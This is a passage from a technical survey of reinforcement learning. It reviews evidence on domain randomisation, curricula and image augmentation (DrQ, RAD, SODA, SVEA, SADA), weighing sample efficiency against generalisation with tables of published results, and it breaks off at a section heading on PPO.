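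The measurement is rough, because individual trials of the best policy ranged from 1 goal to 50 and the training curves come from a single run per setting. Neither the two figures nor the curves establish how quickly sample complexity grows with the number of randomised parameters. The curves compare five setups, four of which leave out a whole group of effects or all of them. Mehta and colleagues cite these curves when they write that the growth seems to be exponential.

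The hand is also an example of the hidden parameter problem from the previous section, since the policy does not observe how heavy or slippery the block is. Without randomisation, networks with and without memory learned equally well in the same time. With full randomisation, a policy with memory did better, reaching a median of 13 goals on the real hand against 3 or 3.5 without it. Five seconds into an episode, whether the block was larger or smaller than average could be predicted from the contents of the memory in 80% of cases. Some of the 100 years therefore probably went into learning to identify the block and the hand as well as to turn the block.

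OpenAI's engineers had chosen the 2018 ranges by hand and kept them fixed throughout training. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) introduced automatic domain randomisation, which widens the ranges as the policy improves. Training starts in one simulated environment, with each parameter's upper and lower limits both set to the value measured on the real robot. In some episodes, the algorithm holds one parameter at one of its limits, draws the rest from their current ranges and records the policy's score. When it has enough scores for that limit, it averages them. It moves the limit outwards by a fixed step if the average is above a high threshold, and moves it back if the average is below a low threshold.

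OpenAI trained two policies for just under 14 days each, with identical networks, settings and computing power. One used hand-set ranges for the simulation's parameters and the other used automatic ranges. In ten trials each on the real hand, the policy with hand-set ranges reached a median of 1 goal and the one with automatic ranges reached 11.5, although their average scores in simulation were close, at 42.5 and 40.5. Judging by the reported entropy figures, the automatic ranges ended up at least 1.6 times as wide per parameter on average. A much longer run with automatic ranges on more machines reached a median of 42 goals on the real hand.

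The same team also tested whether widening the ranges gradually saves experience. They trained four new policies from scratch, each on fixed ranges taken from a different stage of the automatic run. Training took longer when the fixed ranges were wider. The automatic run reached a high score on a separate simulated test sooner than any of the four new policies. So the experience needed for training depends on when the agent encounters variety as well as on how much of it there is.

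Manually set ranges can also go out of date. In 2019, OpenAI retested its 2018 policy on the robot hand after changes to the hardware, and the median number of goals it reached fell from 13 to 2.

Faster simulators have since changed what this experience costs. Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022), in *DeXtreme*, taught the block task to a cheaper four-fingered hand at NVIDIA, with ordinary cameras in place of motion capture. Their simulator ran on graphics processors, with 16,384 copies of the hand on each. Using eight processors, a policy with hand-set ranges converged in about 32 hours, which came to some 42 years of experience. Automatic randomisation took 60 hours, or about 80 years if the simulator ran at the same speed. They estimated every project's bill at cloud prices from October 2022:

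| Project | Ranges | Training time | Estimated cost | Median goals on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Hand-set | 50 hours | $14,280 | 13 |
| OpenAI, 2019 | Automatic | 13.76 days | $215,685 | 11.5 |
| NVIDIA, 2022 | Hand-set | 34 hours | $554 | 9.5 to 14.5 |
| NVIDIA, 2022 | Automatic | 60 hours | $977 | 12 to 20.5 |

The NVIDIA ranges cover tests on three different days. The 2019 cost estimate is probably too high. It assumes 400 servers and 32 graphics processors, but OpenAI trained these comparison policies at a quarter of its usual scale, which would lower the estimate to about $54,000. Even so, faster simulation cut the price of a simulated year with hand-set ranges from about $143 to about $13, while the number of years stayed in the tens. The robot hands differ too much for a closer comparison, and Handa and colleagues trained no policy without randomisation,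 so their results do not show how much extra experience it requires.

Automatic randomisation adjusts each parameter's range separately, so it can widen one at the expense of another, and the result may depend on which range widens first. Handa and colleagues also found that policies trained with the same ranges but different random seeds behaved quite differently on the real hand.

### More levels on the same budget

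The hand experiments compared varied environments with a single one, whereas Cobbe and colleagues compared different amounts of variety. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with four runs per set in each Procgen game, and tested them on unseen levels. In almost every game, agents strongly overfitted the small sets. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap.

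Every agent trained for the same number of steps, so the better generalisation required more levels but no more interaction. Procgen generates levels automatically, but a team that had to design each one would need to do more work.

In many of the games, the agent's score on the training levels rose once the training set had passed a certain size. This is surprising because the agent had more levels to learn in the same number of steps, and in supervised learning, training performance usually falls as the training set grows. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Procgen levels vary a great deal in difficulty, so a large set contains plenty of easy ones, where the agent can learn skills that it then uses on the harder ones.

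This is evidence against a simple trade-off, since the agents trained with more variety did better on both training and test levels after the same amount of experience. The curriculum explanation remains a conjecture, because no experiment tested whether the effect disappears without the easy levels. It also assumes that skills carry over between levels, which is probably easier in Procgen than in the robot hand's simulator because much of a game level is visible on the screen, whereas the friction of a block is not.

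A further test suggests that quick progress on a narrow set of levels may carry over very little to others. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as in many Atari games, and the agents became competent on the first several levels of most games. When the same agents then faced levels in random order, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

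Adding just one training environment improved success in one study, though the evidence is weaker. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, trained groups of simulated warehouse robots to reach their goals without blocking one another in narrow aisles. Training on a second layout as well, with the same total number of steps, raised the average success rate over four test layouts from 34.3% to 57.9% for PPO and from 47.1% to 61.9% for IMPALA, another policy-gradient algorithm.

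Each policy comes from a single training seed, so Müller treats the trend only as an indication. The added training layout is also one of the four test layouts. PPO's average over those four rose by 23.6 percentage points, which a rise of 94.4 points on the added layout alone could explain. For IMPALA, a rise of 59.2 points on that layout would be enough. The result shows that the robots could learn a second layout without extra steps, but not that they became better at unfamiliar ones.

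Müller also trained PPO policies on the original layout plus three small ones designed to provoke traffic jams. These policies succeeded in only 9.7% of episodes, compared with 34.3% for policies trained on the original layout alone. The kind of variety evidently matters, although the 9.7% figure too comes from one seed.

### Choosing what to practise

Sampling environments uniformly wastes experience if the agent learns more from some than from others. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) gives this as the usual reason for replacing uniform sampling, since many sampled levels add little to the agent's progress.

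Mehta and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft gently, varying the strength of its main engine between 8 and 20. Weaker engines make landing harder. An agent trained only on strengths of 8 to 11 did better over the whole range than an agent trained on all of it. Skills learned on the harder landings carried over to the easier ones, but not the reverse.

Usually nobody knows in advance which settings are hard, so Mehta and colleagues trained a second learner to propose them. A classifier compares the agent's behaviour in the proposed simulator with its behaviour in a fixed reference simulator, and the proposer earns reward when the classifier can tell the two apart. As the agent masters a setting, its behaviour there comes to resemble its behaviour in the reference, and the proposer switches to other settings. On the landing task, this worked nearly as well as training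 on the hand-picked range, whereas uniform randomisation failed with weak engines. The method needs some extra simulation, because the agent does not train on its runs in the reference simulator.

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) scores game levels using a signal that PPO already computes. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a value network to predict how much reward is still to come. After each episode, the method scores the level by the average size of the errors in those predictions. Errors are small on levels the agent has mastered, and also on levels far too hard for it, where it always fails and the network correctly predicts failure. They are largest on levels the agent sometimes solves, which is where Jiang and colleagues expect it to learn most.

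The method ranks all the levels played so far by score and replays level i with probability

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_score(i) + ρ · P_stale(i)

P_score is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where β controls how strongly the ranking counts, and P_stale is proportional to the number of episodes since the level last appeared. P_stale is included because scores go out of date as the policy changes. Take three levels ranked first, second and third, last played 10, 30 and 60 episodes ago, with β = 1 and ρ = 0.1. The scores alone would give them probabilities of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. The mixture gives 0.50, 0.28 and 0.22, so the policy trains on the third level slightly more often.

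Jiang and colleagues tested this on Procgen's easy setting, with ten runs per game. Prioritised replay significantly improved scores on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 games compared with uniform sampling. Alone, it matched the previous record, held by the image augmentation method UCB-DrAC. Combining the two raised the average test return by more than 76% over the standard PPO baseline. Since all the agents used the same number of steps, the higher test scores are also a gain in sample efficiency. The method requires only the ability to return to a particular level, not control over how levels are made.

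*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) describes ACCEL, which also alters the levels. ACCEL stores levels with high estimated regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return on that level. It alternates between trying newly generated levels and replaying stored ones, and it makes altered versions of the stored levels, which it keeps if their regret is high enough. Choosing levels by regret rather than by lowest return avoids favouring impossible levels, which have the lowest return but zero regret because no agent could do better.

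ACCEL trains one general agent on a single desktop graphics processor, whereas some earlier methods needed a whole population of agents. In theory, if training reaches an equilibrium, the agent's policy minimises its worst regret over all levels. However, training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and the true regret is unknown because computing it would require the best policy for every level. The theoretical result also concerns robustness and does not limit how much experience training takes.

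### One policy for every race track

Green and colleagues combine these ideas in a drone-racing study that measures both breadth and speed, and they argue that their results count against a strict trade-off between the two. The task is to fly a small drone through a series of gates as fast as possible. The policy receives the drone's motion and the positions of the next two gates, but not a map of the track.

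Earlier curricula often introduced tasks one after another, but in drone racing this can make an agent forget earlier tracks. Green and colleagues trained an agent on four tracks in turn, for 125 million steps each. Every time the track changed, the agent's success rate on the previous ones fell to zero and never recovered. Their general policy therefore learns from 96 simulated drones at once, each of which can fly its own track.

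When a policy stops improving on a track, the algorithm replaces it. For each track it takes the rewards from the last 600 rounds of training and computes their rank correlation with time, ρ, which is near zero when the reward has levelled off. It then switches to a new track with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 1000ρ²)

The switch is certain when ρ is 0, about 9% likely when ρ is 0.1, and about 0.4% likely when ρ is 0.5. A training run made roughly 3,000 switches.

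New tracks come from a generator that draws a smooth closed curve through random points and places gates along it at regular intervals, facing the direction of flight. The generator rejects tracks with gates too close together or too near the edge of the space. Because the gates lie on the curve, every track has at least one smooth path through them, which random gate placement would not ensure.

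The study scores a policy by averaging 1 divided by its fastest lap time over 40 unseen tracks, with zero for any track it fails to complete. The general policy scored 0.1652, a reported 7.4-fold improvement over the 0.0222 of the best earlier method, Environment as Policy, which came from the same laboratory. The difference in success rates was larger, at 69.8% against 2.4%. A version of the general policy that flies from camera images had a success rate of 60.8% but scored only 0.052, so it presumably flew much more slowly.

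Comparisons with and without each component show that the track generator and weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, contributed more than adaptive track switching did. Replacing the generator with random gates halved the score, to 0.081. Adding weight decay raised the score by about half, from 0.111 to 0.165. Without weight decay, compared with keeping the same tracks, replacing them on a plateau improved the score by about 10%, and replacing them at random lowered it by 3%. Memory, which helped the robot hand, lowered the drone's score by 13%, probably because the policy already observes everything it needs.

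Green and colleagues compared lap times on four tracks that people had designed:

| Track | General policy | Single-track specialist | Earlier general method | General policy's extra time over the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.94 s | 2.55 s | 4.75 s | 15% |
| BigS | 4.51 s | 4.10 s | 7.51 s | 10% |
| Kidney | 3.20 s | 2.34 s | 4.94 s | 37% |
| SplitS | 5.14 s | 4.70 s | crashed | 9% |

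The "14.52% slower" in the first section is the difference in lap time as a share of the general policy's own time. As a share of the specialist's time, which is what the phrase would normally mean, the difference averages about 18%. The general policy is 37.73% faster than the earlier method on the three tracks that both completed. It flew all four tracks on a real drone without a crash, with lap times about 6.6% longer than in simulation.

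The specialists' speed depends heavily on memorising one path. Green and colleagues put an extra gate on the path that a specialist already flew, so it did not have to change course. The specialist cleared the gate, then lost stability and crashed. Another specialist turned the wrong way at the first gate of a new track because its training track had required that turn.

The new policy beats the older one on both speed and breadth, so the older one gave up more speed than it had to. This disproves a strict trade-off only if "strict" means that any gain in breadth must reduce speed. The loss of speed is now much smaller, but no general policy in the study matches a specialist on the specialist's own track. The remaining 18% gap does not seem to come from too little training, since training beyond 500 million steps brought no significant improvement on unseen tracks.

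The general policy also used more experience, training for 500 million steps, whereas the specialists converged within about 25 million. Its training took only two hours on one graphics processor, so the extra experience hardly matters for a team with a fast simulator.

The evidence for breadth has limits. The same generator produced the training tracks and 31 of the 40 test tracks, and the policy still fails on about 30% of the test tracks. Green and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested moving gates, new obstacles or very different kinds of track.

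The general policy is also a good starting point for training a specialist. After further training on a single track, it converged in 23.19% of the iterations that a specialist needs from scratch, and ended up with lower lap times. If a specialist takes 25 million steps to train from scratch, this saves about 19 million steps per track, which makes up for the initial 500 million steps after about 26 tracks. The extra training recovers the lost speed but probably makes the policy worse on other tracks, since the agent in the four-track experiment quickly forgot every track it was no longer flying.

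## Image augmentation in Q-learning

Image augmentation seems to avoid the extra environment steps that a varied simulator requires. The agent practises in one plain scene, and the training program shifts or recolours the stored images afterwards. Small shifts have quadrupled some agents' scores after the same number of steps, while recolouring has kept similar agents from learning a task at all. Most research into why the effects differ concerns agents that learn from stored experience.

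### How an off-policy agent learns from images

An off-policy agent learns from old experience as well as new. After every step, it saves the state, action, reward and next state as a transition (s, a, r, s′) in a large memory called the replay buffer. It trains on random batches from this buffer, so one environment step can contribute to many updates. When the agent learns from camera images, the state is typically a stack of the last three frames, which lets the agent infer how fast things are moving.

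The agent uses the batches to train Q(s, a), an estimate of the return it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. The program does not wait for the end of the episode to correct this estimate. It adds the reward that followed to the agent's own estimate for the next state, which gives the Q-target

y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q_target(s′, a′)

and adjusts the network's weights to reduce (Q(s, a) − y)². The discount factor γ, often 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Training one estimate towards another in this way is bootstrapping. Q_target is a second copy of the network whose weights trail behind the main ones, moving perhaps 1% of the way towards them at each update. This keeps the target from jumping every time the main network changes.

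Finding the best a′ is easy in a game with 15 buttons but hard for a robot whose joint torques can take any value in a range. Actor-critic algorithms such as SAC therefore train a second network, the actor, to propose an action, and the Q-function is the critic that scores it. Both take images as input, so they usually share an encoder, a stack of convolutional layers that turns pixels into a grid of features. Usually only the critic's error updates the encoder's weights, and the actor uses the resulting features.

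### Small shifts speed up learning

Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, trained SAC on images from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk or swinging a pole upright on a cart. They tried five encoders with between 220,000 and 2.4 million weights on three tasks. Larger encoders did worse, except on the walking task, where all five did poorly. They interpret the drop in performance as overfitting to the small number of images in the replay buffer.

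Their remedy is to shift the images at random. Each time the program draws an 84 × 84 image from the buffer, it pads each side with four pixels by repeating the edge pixels, then cuts out a random 84 × 84 patch. The image moves by up to four pixels in each direction, so one stored image yields 9 × 9 = 81 possible versions. With these shifts, all five encoders performed about equally well, and the walking task became learnable.

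The justification is that a small shift does not change the value of any action. If f(s, ν) is the state after a random transformation ν, the assumption is

Q(f(s, ν), a) = Q(s, a) for every state s, action a and transformation ν

Under this assumption, the algorithm can also average the Q-target over K shifted copies of the next image, and the critic's error over M shifted copies of the current one. DrQ (Kostrikov et al.) uses K = 2 and M = 2.

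Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, arrived at nearly the same recipe independently. Their method, RAD, transforms the pictures and leaves the algorithm alone, which amounts to DrQ with K = M = 1. They compared it with plain SAC, and with SAC given the simulator's exact positions and velocities in place of pictures. The table gives averages over six tasks, with ten seeds each for RAD:

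| Agent | After 100,000 steps | After 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| SAC from pictures, no augmentation | 152 | 218 |
| SAC from pictures, with random translation or cropping (RAD) | 717 | 898 |
| SAC from exact positions and velocities | 774 | 902 |

Translation almost closed the gap between learning from pictures and learning from the true state. DrQ's results on the same six tasks are similar, at 688 points after 100,000 steps and 882 after 500,000. To find out why cropping works, Laskin and colleagues separately tested its two effects, moving the picture and hiding its edges. Nearly all the benefit came from the movement. In some tasks, two spare pixels of height and width were enough.

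These are gains in sample efficiency only, because the agents trained and tested in the same scene.

### What a hundred runs changed

A training run depends on random numbers, such as the initial weights and exploratory actions, so two runs of one algorithm can end with quite different scores. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much this matters on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Most published results on the benchmark used three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran each of five algorithms, including DrQ, 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

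The median score across games, the usual summary, varied so much that published figures were far above or below the values expected from many runs. Even two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could have medians that differed by 20%. SPR, a newer algorithm than DrQ, had a median 0.08 higher on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is average human play. Increasing the number of runs from 5 to 100 changed SPR's expected median by 0.03, more than a third of that difference. Other reported gains disappeared altogether. CURL, which also trains on cropped images, had reported a higher median than the older algorithm DER, but that figure used CURL's best score during training instead of its final score, and DER did better when both were measured the same way.

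Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed existing runs of nine methods on the DeepMind Control Suite, including RAD and DrQ. Most did not reliably rank above the methods they were reported to beat, and Agarwal and colleagues call many of the reported improvements "spurious". This undermines the ranking of RAD, DrQ and competing methods. It probably does not affect the main finding that small shifts help, because a rise from 218 to 898 points is much larger than the spread between seeds, and two groups found the benefit independently. But it is a reason for caution about the methods below, all of which were originally tested with only five seeds.

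### When stronger changes help and when they hurt

An agent trained only on shifted images still fails when the colours change. Two stronger transformations are meant to address this. Random convolution passes the image through one convolutional layer with random weights, which scrambles colours and textures but keeps shapes. Random overlay blends the image in equal parts with an unrelated photograph.

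Laskin and colleagues tested six transformations on the walking task, singly and in ordered pairs. Most combinations beat plain SAC, which scores below 200 there, but random cropping alone was best by a large margin, and adding any other transformation to it lowered the score. Later papers cite this study as evidence that most augmentations reduce sample efficiency, which is true relative to an agent that already uses crops or shifts but not relative to one that uses no augmentation. These papers use crops or shifts in every method and call agents with only those transformations "unaugmented", so the loss of sample efficiency they discuss is relative to DrQ or RAD.

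Whether a strong augmentation improves generalisation depends on how the test scenes differ from the training scenes. Laskin and colleagues also trained PPO on Procgen games for 20 million steps, with three runs each. In BigFish, with 200 training levels, cropping raised the score on unseen levels from 4.3 to 6.7, whereas random convolution lowered it to 1.2. Cropping with only 100 training levels scored 5.4, which is still higher than the score with 200 levels and no augmentation. In a modified CoinRun, where the test levels had backgrounds and characters that never appeared in training, random convolution and other colour changes generalised better than cropping.

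The conflict is clearest in a simulated robot arm experiment in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) trained the arm in one scene, then tested it there and in 25 scenes with different colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. With shifts alone, the arm reached a target in 100% of attempts in the training scene and 60% in the altered scenes. Adding random convolution lowered success in the training scene to 59% but raised it to 77% in the altered scenes, which is the usual trade-off of slower learning for better generalisation. On a harder task, pushing a cube to a mark, random convolution reduced success in both settings, from 76% to 13% in the training scene and from 26% to 12% in the altered ones.

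### Why a random target does damage

Hansen and colleagues trace the harm to two problems, one of which concerns the Q-target. RAD and DrQ transform both the current image and the next one, so the estimated value of the next state depends on the random transformation applied to it.

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the target network estimates the next state's value as 50 from the unaugmented image, 38 from one recoloured version and 56 from another. The estimates differ because the network has not yet learned to ignore colour.

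| Next picture | Estimated value | Q-target |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50 | 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5 |
| First recolouring | 38 | 1 + 0.99 × 38 = 38.6 |
| Second recolouring | 56 | 1 + 0.99 × 56 = 56.4 |

The same stored transition can therefore pull Q(s, a) towards 38.6 in one batch and 56.4 in another. The targets differ by almost 18, although the task is the same and the only real information in the transition is a reward of 1.

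Bootstrapping then spreads the error. If Q(s, a) settled at 38.6, the transition leading into s would get a target of 1 + 0.99 × 38.6 = 39.2 instead of the correct 51.0. Ten steps earlier, about 90% of the error would remain. In practice each update moves the estimate only a little, so many errors cancel out. But the noise slows learning, and Q-learning with neural networks and stored data is prone to diverge even without this noise. In SAC the actor also chooses a′ from the altered image, so the target may include the value of a bad action.

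Averaging over several altered copies, as DrQ does, reduces the noise. With K independent copies, the variance of the average is 1/K of the variance for a single copy. Averaging does not remove a consistent error, however. The two recoloured targets in the example average 47.5, still 3 points below the clean one. Averaging is also slow. Hansen and colleagues found that higher values of K and M improved DrQ's sample efficiency under random convolution, but DrQ needed about six times the computing time to match the method they propose.

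They also measured how much altering an image changed the estimates of fully trained DrQ agents. Even a small shift changed them somewhat, while random convolution, overlay, and a combination of rotation, scaling and translation changed them a lot. Those agents had trained only on shifts, so unfamiliar transformations would be expected to affect them more. The measurement shows how large the error is when a strong transformation is new to the network, but not how much of it remains after training with that transformation.

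### When altered pictures dominate training

The other problem is what Hansen and colleagues call over-regularisation. Regularisation keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, and small shifts do this usefully. With a strong transformation, however, the critic must learn to give the same value to thousands of colourings of a scene before it has learned what the scene is worth. Its errors on the altered images are large and determine most of each update, so its estimates for clean images get worse. The agent acts on clean images while it collects experience, and the target network has the same errors because it copies the main network's weights.

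Leaving the next image unaugmented can reduce noise in the target, and including unaugmented images in the critic's training can reduce over-regularisation. SODA, SVEA and SADA differ in how they divide augmented and unaugmented images between the parts of the agent.

### SODA keeps augmentation away from the policy

Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, left the reinforcement learning unchanged. Their method, SODA, trains the actor and critic only on clean pictures, which here means pictures with a random crop. After every second update, the program trains the shared encoder on a separate task:

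1. It draws a stored picture o and makes a strongly altered copy o′.
2. It passes o′ through the encoder and two small networks, which gives a list of 100 numbers, ẑ.
3. It passes the clean o through a slow-moving copy of the encoder and of the first small network, which gives another list, z*.
4. It adjusts the encoder and the small networks to make ẑ point in the same direction as z*.

The loss is

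L_SODA = ‖ ẑ/‖ẑ‖ − z*/‖z*‖ ‖²

which is 0 when the lists point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles. An encoder that keeps this loss low has learned to discard whatever the alteration changed. An encoder that gave the same output for every picture would also have zero loss, but it would be useless to the critic, whose training therefore works against it.

Hansen and Wang tested SODA on five DeepMind Control tasks with five runs each. According to Hansen and colleagues, who adopted the same set-up, training lasted 500,000 frames. With random convolution, SODA learned about as fast in the training scene as SAC with crops alone. SAC trained directly on the convolved pictures either failed or levelled off at a lower score. The next table gives average scores over the five tasks when the background became an unfamiliar video:

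| Strong change | SAC with crops only | SAC trained directly on altered pictures | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random convolution | 521 | 277 | 583 |
| Random overlay | 521 | 743 | 810 |

Most of the difference comes from the choice of transformation. Overlay helped a great deal even without SODA, whereas convolution hurt performance without SODA and helped little when combined with it. Hansen and Wang suggest that convolution doesn't prepare an agent for video backgrounds because it varies too few features, such as textures and local colours.

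The same pattern appeared when a robot arm had to push a cube. In the training scene, SAC with crops earned an average return of 14.5, random convolution reduced this to 0.2, and SODA restored it to 14.4. In scenes with unfamiliar colours, though, SODA with convolution earned only 1.4, compared with 7.2 for crops alone, so convolution did not improve generalisation. With overlay, SODA earned 21.3 in the training scene and 18.0 with unfamiliar colours. Training SAC directly on overlays did not lower the training return either, with 15.8 in the training scene and 13.5 with unfamiliar colours. Evidently, a strong transformation does not always slow learning, even without SODA.

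SODA's own price is extra computation, since it trains additional networks on a task that has no direct connection with reward.

### SVEA keeps the target clean

Hansen and colleagues' own method, SVEA, needs no separate task. It computes the target from the clean next picture only:

y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q_target(s′, a′)

and trains the critic on the current picture twice, once clean and once altered:

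L_SVEA = α (Q(s, a) − y)² + β (Q(s_aug, a) − y)²

with α = β = 0.5 in most experiments. The actor trains on clean pictures only. It is supposed to become robust indirectly, because it shares an encoder with a critic that has learned to handle altered pictures.

In the earlier example, y is now always 50.5. If the critic estimates 48 for the clean current picture and 40 for the altered one, the loss is 0.5 × 2.5² + 0.5 × 10.5² = 58.25, and both estimates move up towards 50.5. With an altered target, an unlucky draw would have moved the estimate of 40 down towards 38.6. SVEA processes the clean and altered pictures in one batch, so it needs no extra passes through the network, but each pass handles twice as many pictures.

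Hansen and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 frames on five DeepMind Control tasks with six different strong transformations and five seeds. SVEA learned faster than DrQ with the same transformation in 27 of the 30 combinations, and about as fast as DrQ with shifts alone. Averaged over the five tasks, the scores in altered scenes were:

| Method | Random colours | Video background | Video in place of background and floor |
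|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ, shifts only | 603 | 578 | 139 |
| SODA, overlay | 826 | 810 | 442 |
| SVEA, overlay | 889 | 848 | 468 |

SVEA's improvement over DrQ is far too large to be due to variation between random seeds. Its ranking above SODA is much less certain, because the lead is only 5 to 8% and Hansen and colleagues took the SODA scores from the earlier paper.

On the robot arm, SVEA with random convolution reached the target in 100% of attempts in the training scene, the same as with shifts alone. In altered scenes it succeeded in 89% of attempts, more than with either shifts alone or plain convolution. On the pushing task, it succeeded in 72% of attempts in the training scene and 48% in altered scenes, compared with 76% and 26% for shifts alone. SVEA thus avoided almost all of the harm from augmentation that had made the arm fail before.

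An ablation, in which Hansen and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, gives some idea of which problem mattered more. It covers one task, the walking figure, with random convolution:

| Pictures used to train the critic | Next picture in the target | Training scene | Unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted only (DrQ) | Shifted | 892 | 520 |
| Convolved only | Convolved | 560 | 569 |
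| Convolved only | Clean | 596 | 569 |
| Clean and convolved | Convolved | 872 | 605 |
| Clean and convolved (SVEA) | Clean | 833 | 760 |

On this task, over-regularisation explains the slow learning better than noisy targets do. Cleaning the target alone raised the training score only from 560 to 596, well within the spread between seeds, whereas mixing in clean images raised it to 872 even though the target remained noisy. The clean target seems to have helped generalisation instead, raising the score in unfamiliar colours from 605 to 760, although both figures have a standard deviation of nearly 150. The identical scores of 569 also have identical standard deviations, so one of them may be a copying error.

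This does not refute the argument from target variance. Hansen and colleagues measured higher target variance in DrQ than in SVEA when both trained with convolution, and report that both parts of SVEA contributed across their tasks. But a noisy target alone does not seem enough to slow learning, at least with this transformation.

SVEA removes most, and possibly all, of the loss in sample efficiency caused by colour changes. Its score of 833 in the training scene is a little below DrQ's 892, but the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of SVEA's runs. Hansen and colleagues compare learning curves and final scores but do not count the steps each method needs to reach a given score, so a modest remaining loss would be hard to see. They also tried a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and has no convolutional layers, as the encoder. On the walking task, DrQ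 then scored 920 in the training scene but 94 in unfamiliar colours, while SVEA scored 918 and 877. Strong augmentation therefore greatly improved generalisation with no visible loss in the training scene. Training with the transformer took about six days on one graphics processor, compared with one day for the convolutional encoder.

### Rotations and large shifts have to reach the actor

SVEA assumes that the encoder can learn to produce the same features for a clean image and an augmented one, in which case the actor never needs to train on augmented images. Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024), in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this works only for photometric changes, which affect colour and light but leave every object in place.

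A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the whole image. A filter can learn to respond to the edge of a leg whatever the leg's colour, so a red figure and a green one can produce nearly the same grid of features. Geometric changes, such as rotations and large shifts, move the leg to another part of the image, and its features move with it. The actor's layers above the encoder then receive a grid unlike any they have trained on. The critic trains on these grids, but that training does not update those layers of the actor. Even with colour changes, the critic's own layers, which the actor does not share, may learn some of the robustness.

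Rotation in these experiments turns only the image, as if someone had tilted the camera, so the correct joint torques stay the same. It can still make the state much harder to infer. For example, a hanging pole rotated by 180 degrees looks like a balanced one, and presumably only the floor and background distinguish the two.

Almuzairee and colleagues' method, SADA, keeps SVEA's critic, with its clean target and mixed batch, and changes the actor's training. For each picture o and altered copy o_aug, the actor proposes an action for both, and the critic scores both actions while looking at the clean picture:

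L_actor = −½ [ Q(o, π(o)) + Q(o, π(o_aug)) ]

When the actor outputs a torque for a rotated image, the critic evaluates that torque using the upright image, where its Q-value estimates are more reliable. The actor therefore learns to handle rotation without adding noise to the Q-values it learns from.

They reran DrQ, naive augmentation (DrQ trained only on strongly altered pictures) and SVEA on six DeepMind Control tasks, with a million steps and five seeds. For every picture, the program drew one of six strong transformations: a shift of up to 16 pixels, a rotation of up to 180 degrees, both together, convolution, overlay, or convolution and overlay together. The tests covered twelve kinds of altered scene, half geometric and half photometric. Average scores were:

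| Method | Geometric changes | Colour and video changes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ, small shifts only | 184 | 322 | 253 |
| DrQ, naive strong augmentation | 217 | 246 | 231 |
| SVEA | 232 | 527 | 380 |
| SADA without augmentation in the critic | 655 | 432 | 543 |
| SADA | 690 | 658 | 674 |

SVEA handled colour changes well but did hardly better than DrQ on rotations and shifts. Training the actor on augmented images accounts for nearly all of SADA's gain in the geometric scenes, since the version with a critic trained only on unaugmented images also scores 655. For colour changes, training the critic on augmented images matters as well.

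A test on Meta-World, a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks, supports the same explanation. Training used a large shift as its only strong transformation, and the test scenes were also strongly shifted. Averaged over five tasks, DrQ succeeded in 2% of attempts, SVEA in 30%, naive augmentation in 50% and SADA in 68%. Naive augmentation presumably beat the more careful SVEA because, unlike SVEA, it trains the actor on strongly shifted images.

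Almuzairee and colleagues report that, averaged over the tasks, SADA learned about as fast in the original training scene as DrQ with small shifts. Results on individual tasks varied more. On Cheetah run, where a two-legged figure has to run fast, DrQ scored 341 in mildly recoloured scenes, the test closest to the training scene. SADA scored 252 on this test after training with all six transformations and 368 after training with colour changes only. The wider range of transformations therefore probably lowered SADA's score on this task.

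Some training runs also seem to have failed. After training with geometric changes only, SADA averaged 729 on the walking task in strongly rotated scenes, with a standard deviation of 367. Four good runs and one that learned nothing would give about these figures, and the results for catching a ball in a cup have the same pattern. On average, SADA removes most of the loss in sample efficiency from augmentation, but individual runs may still fail.

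The rerun also gives some evidence on whether naive augmentation makes agents permanently worse or only slows their learning. With colour changes alone, naive augmentation scored an average of 739 in strongly recoloured scenes after a million steps, compared with 778 for SVEA and 846 for SADA. On three of the six tasks it came within 40 points of SADA. On the walking task it reached 907, whereas Hansen and colleagues' agents with naive random convolution had reached 569 in unfamiliar colours after half as many steps. The two studies used different mixtures of transformations and different settings, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that longer training makes up much of the damage on the easier tasks. On the pole swing-up and ball-catching tasks, naive augmentation was still more than 200 points behind SADA after a million steps, and these results do not show whether it would have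 caught up with longer training.

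## Image augmentation in policy-gradient and world-model agents

DrQ, SVEA and SODA learn a Q-function from stored transitions, which remain usable whichever policy produced them. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO also depend on the probability that the agent would take each recorded action, and altering the image changes that probability. In agents that plan with a learned model, misreading one image can distort every step of a plan. Researchers have found fixes for both problems, and some improve generalisation with little or no loss of sample efficiency.

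### Why PPO's ratio fails on altered pictures

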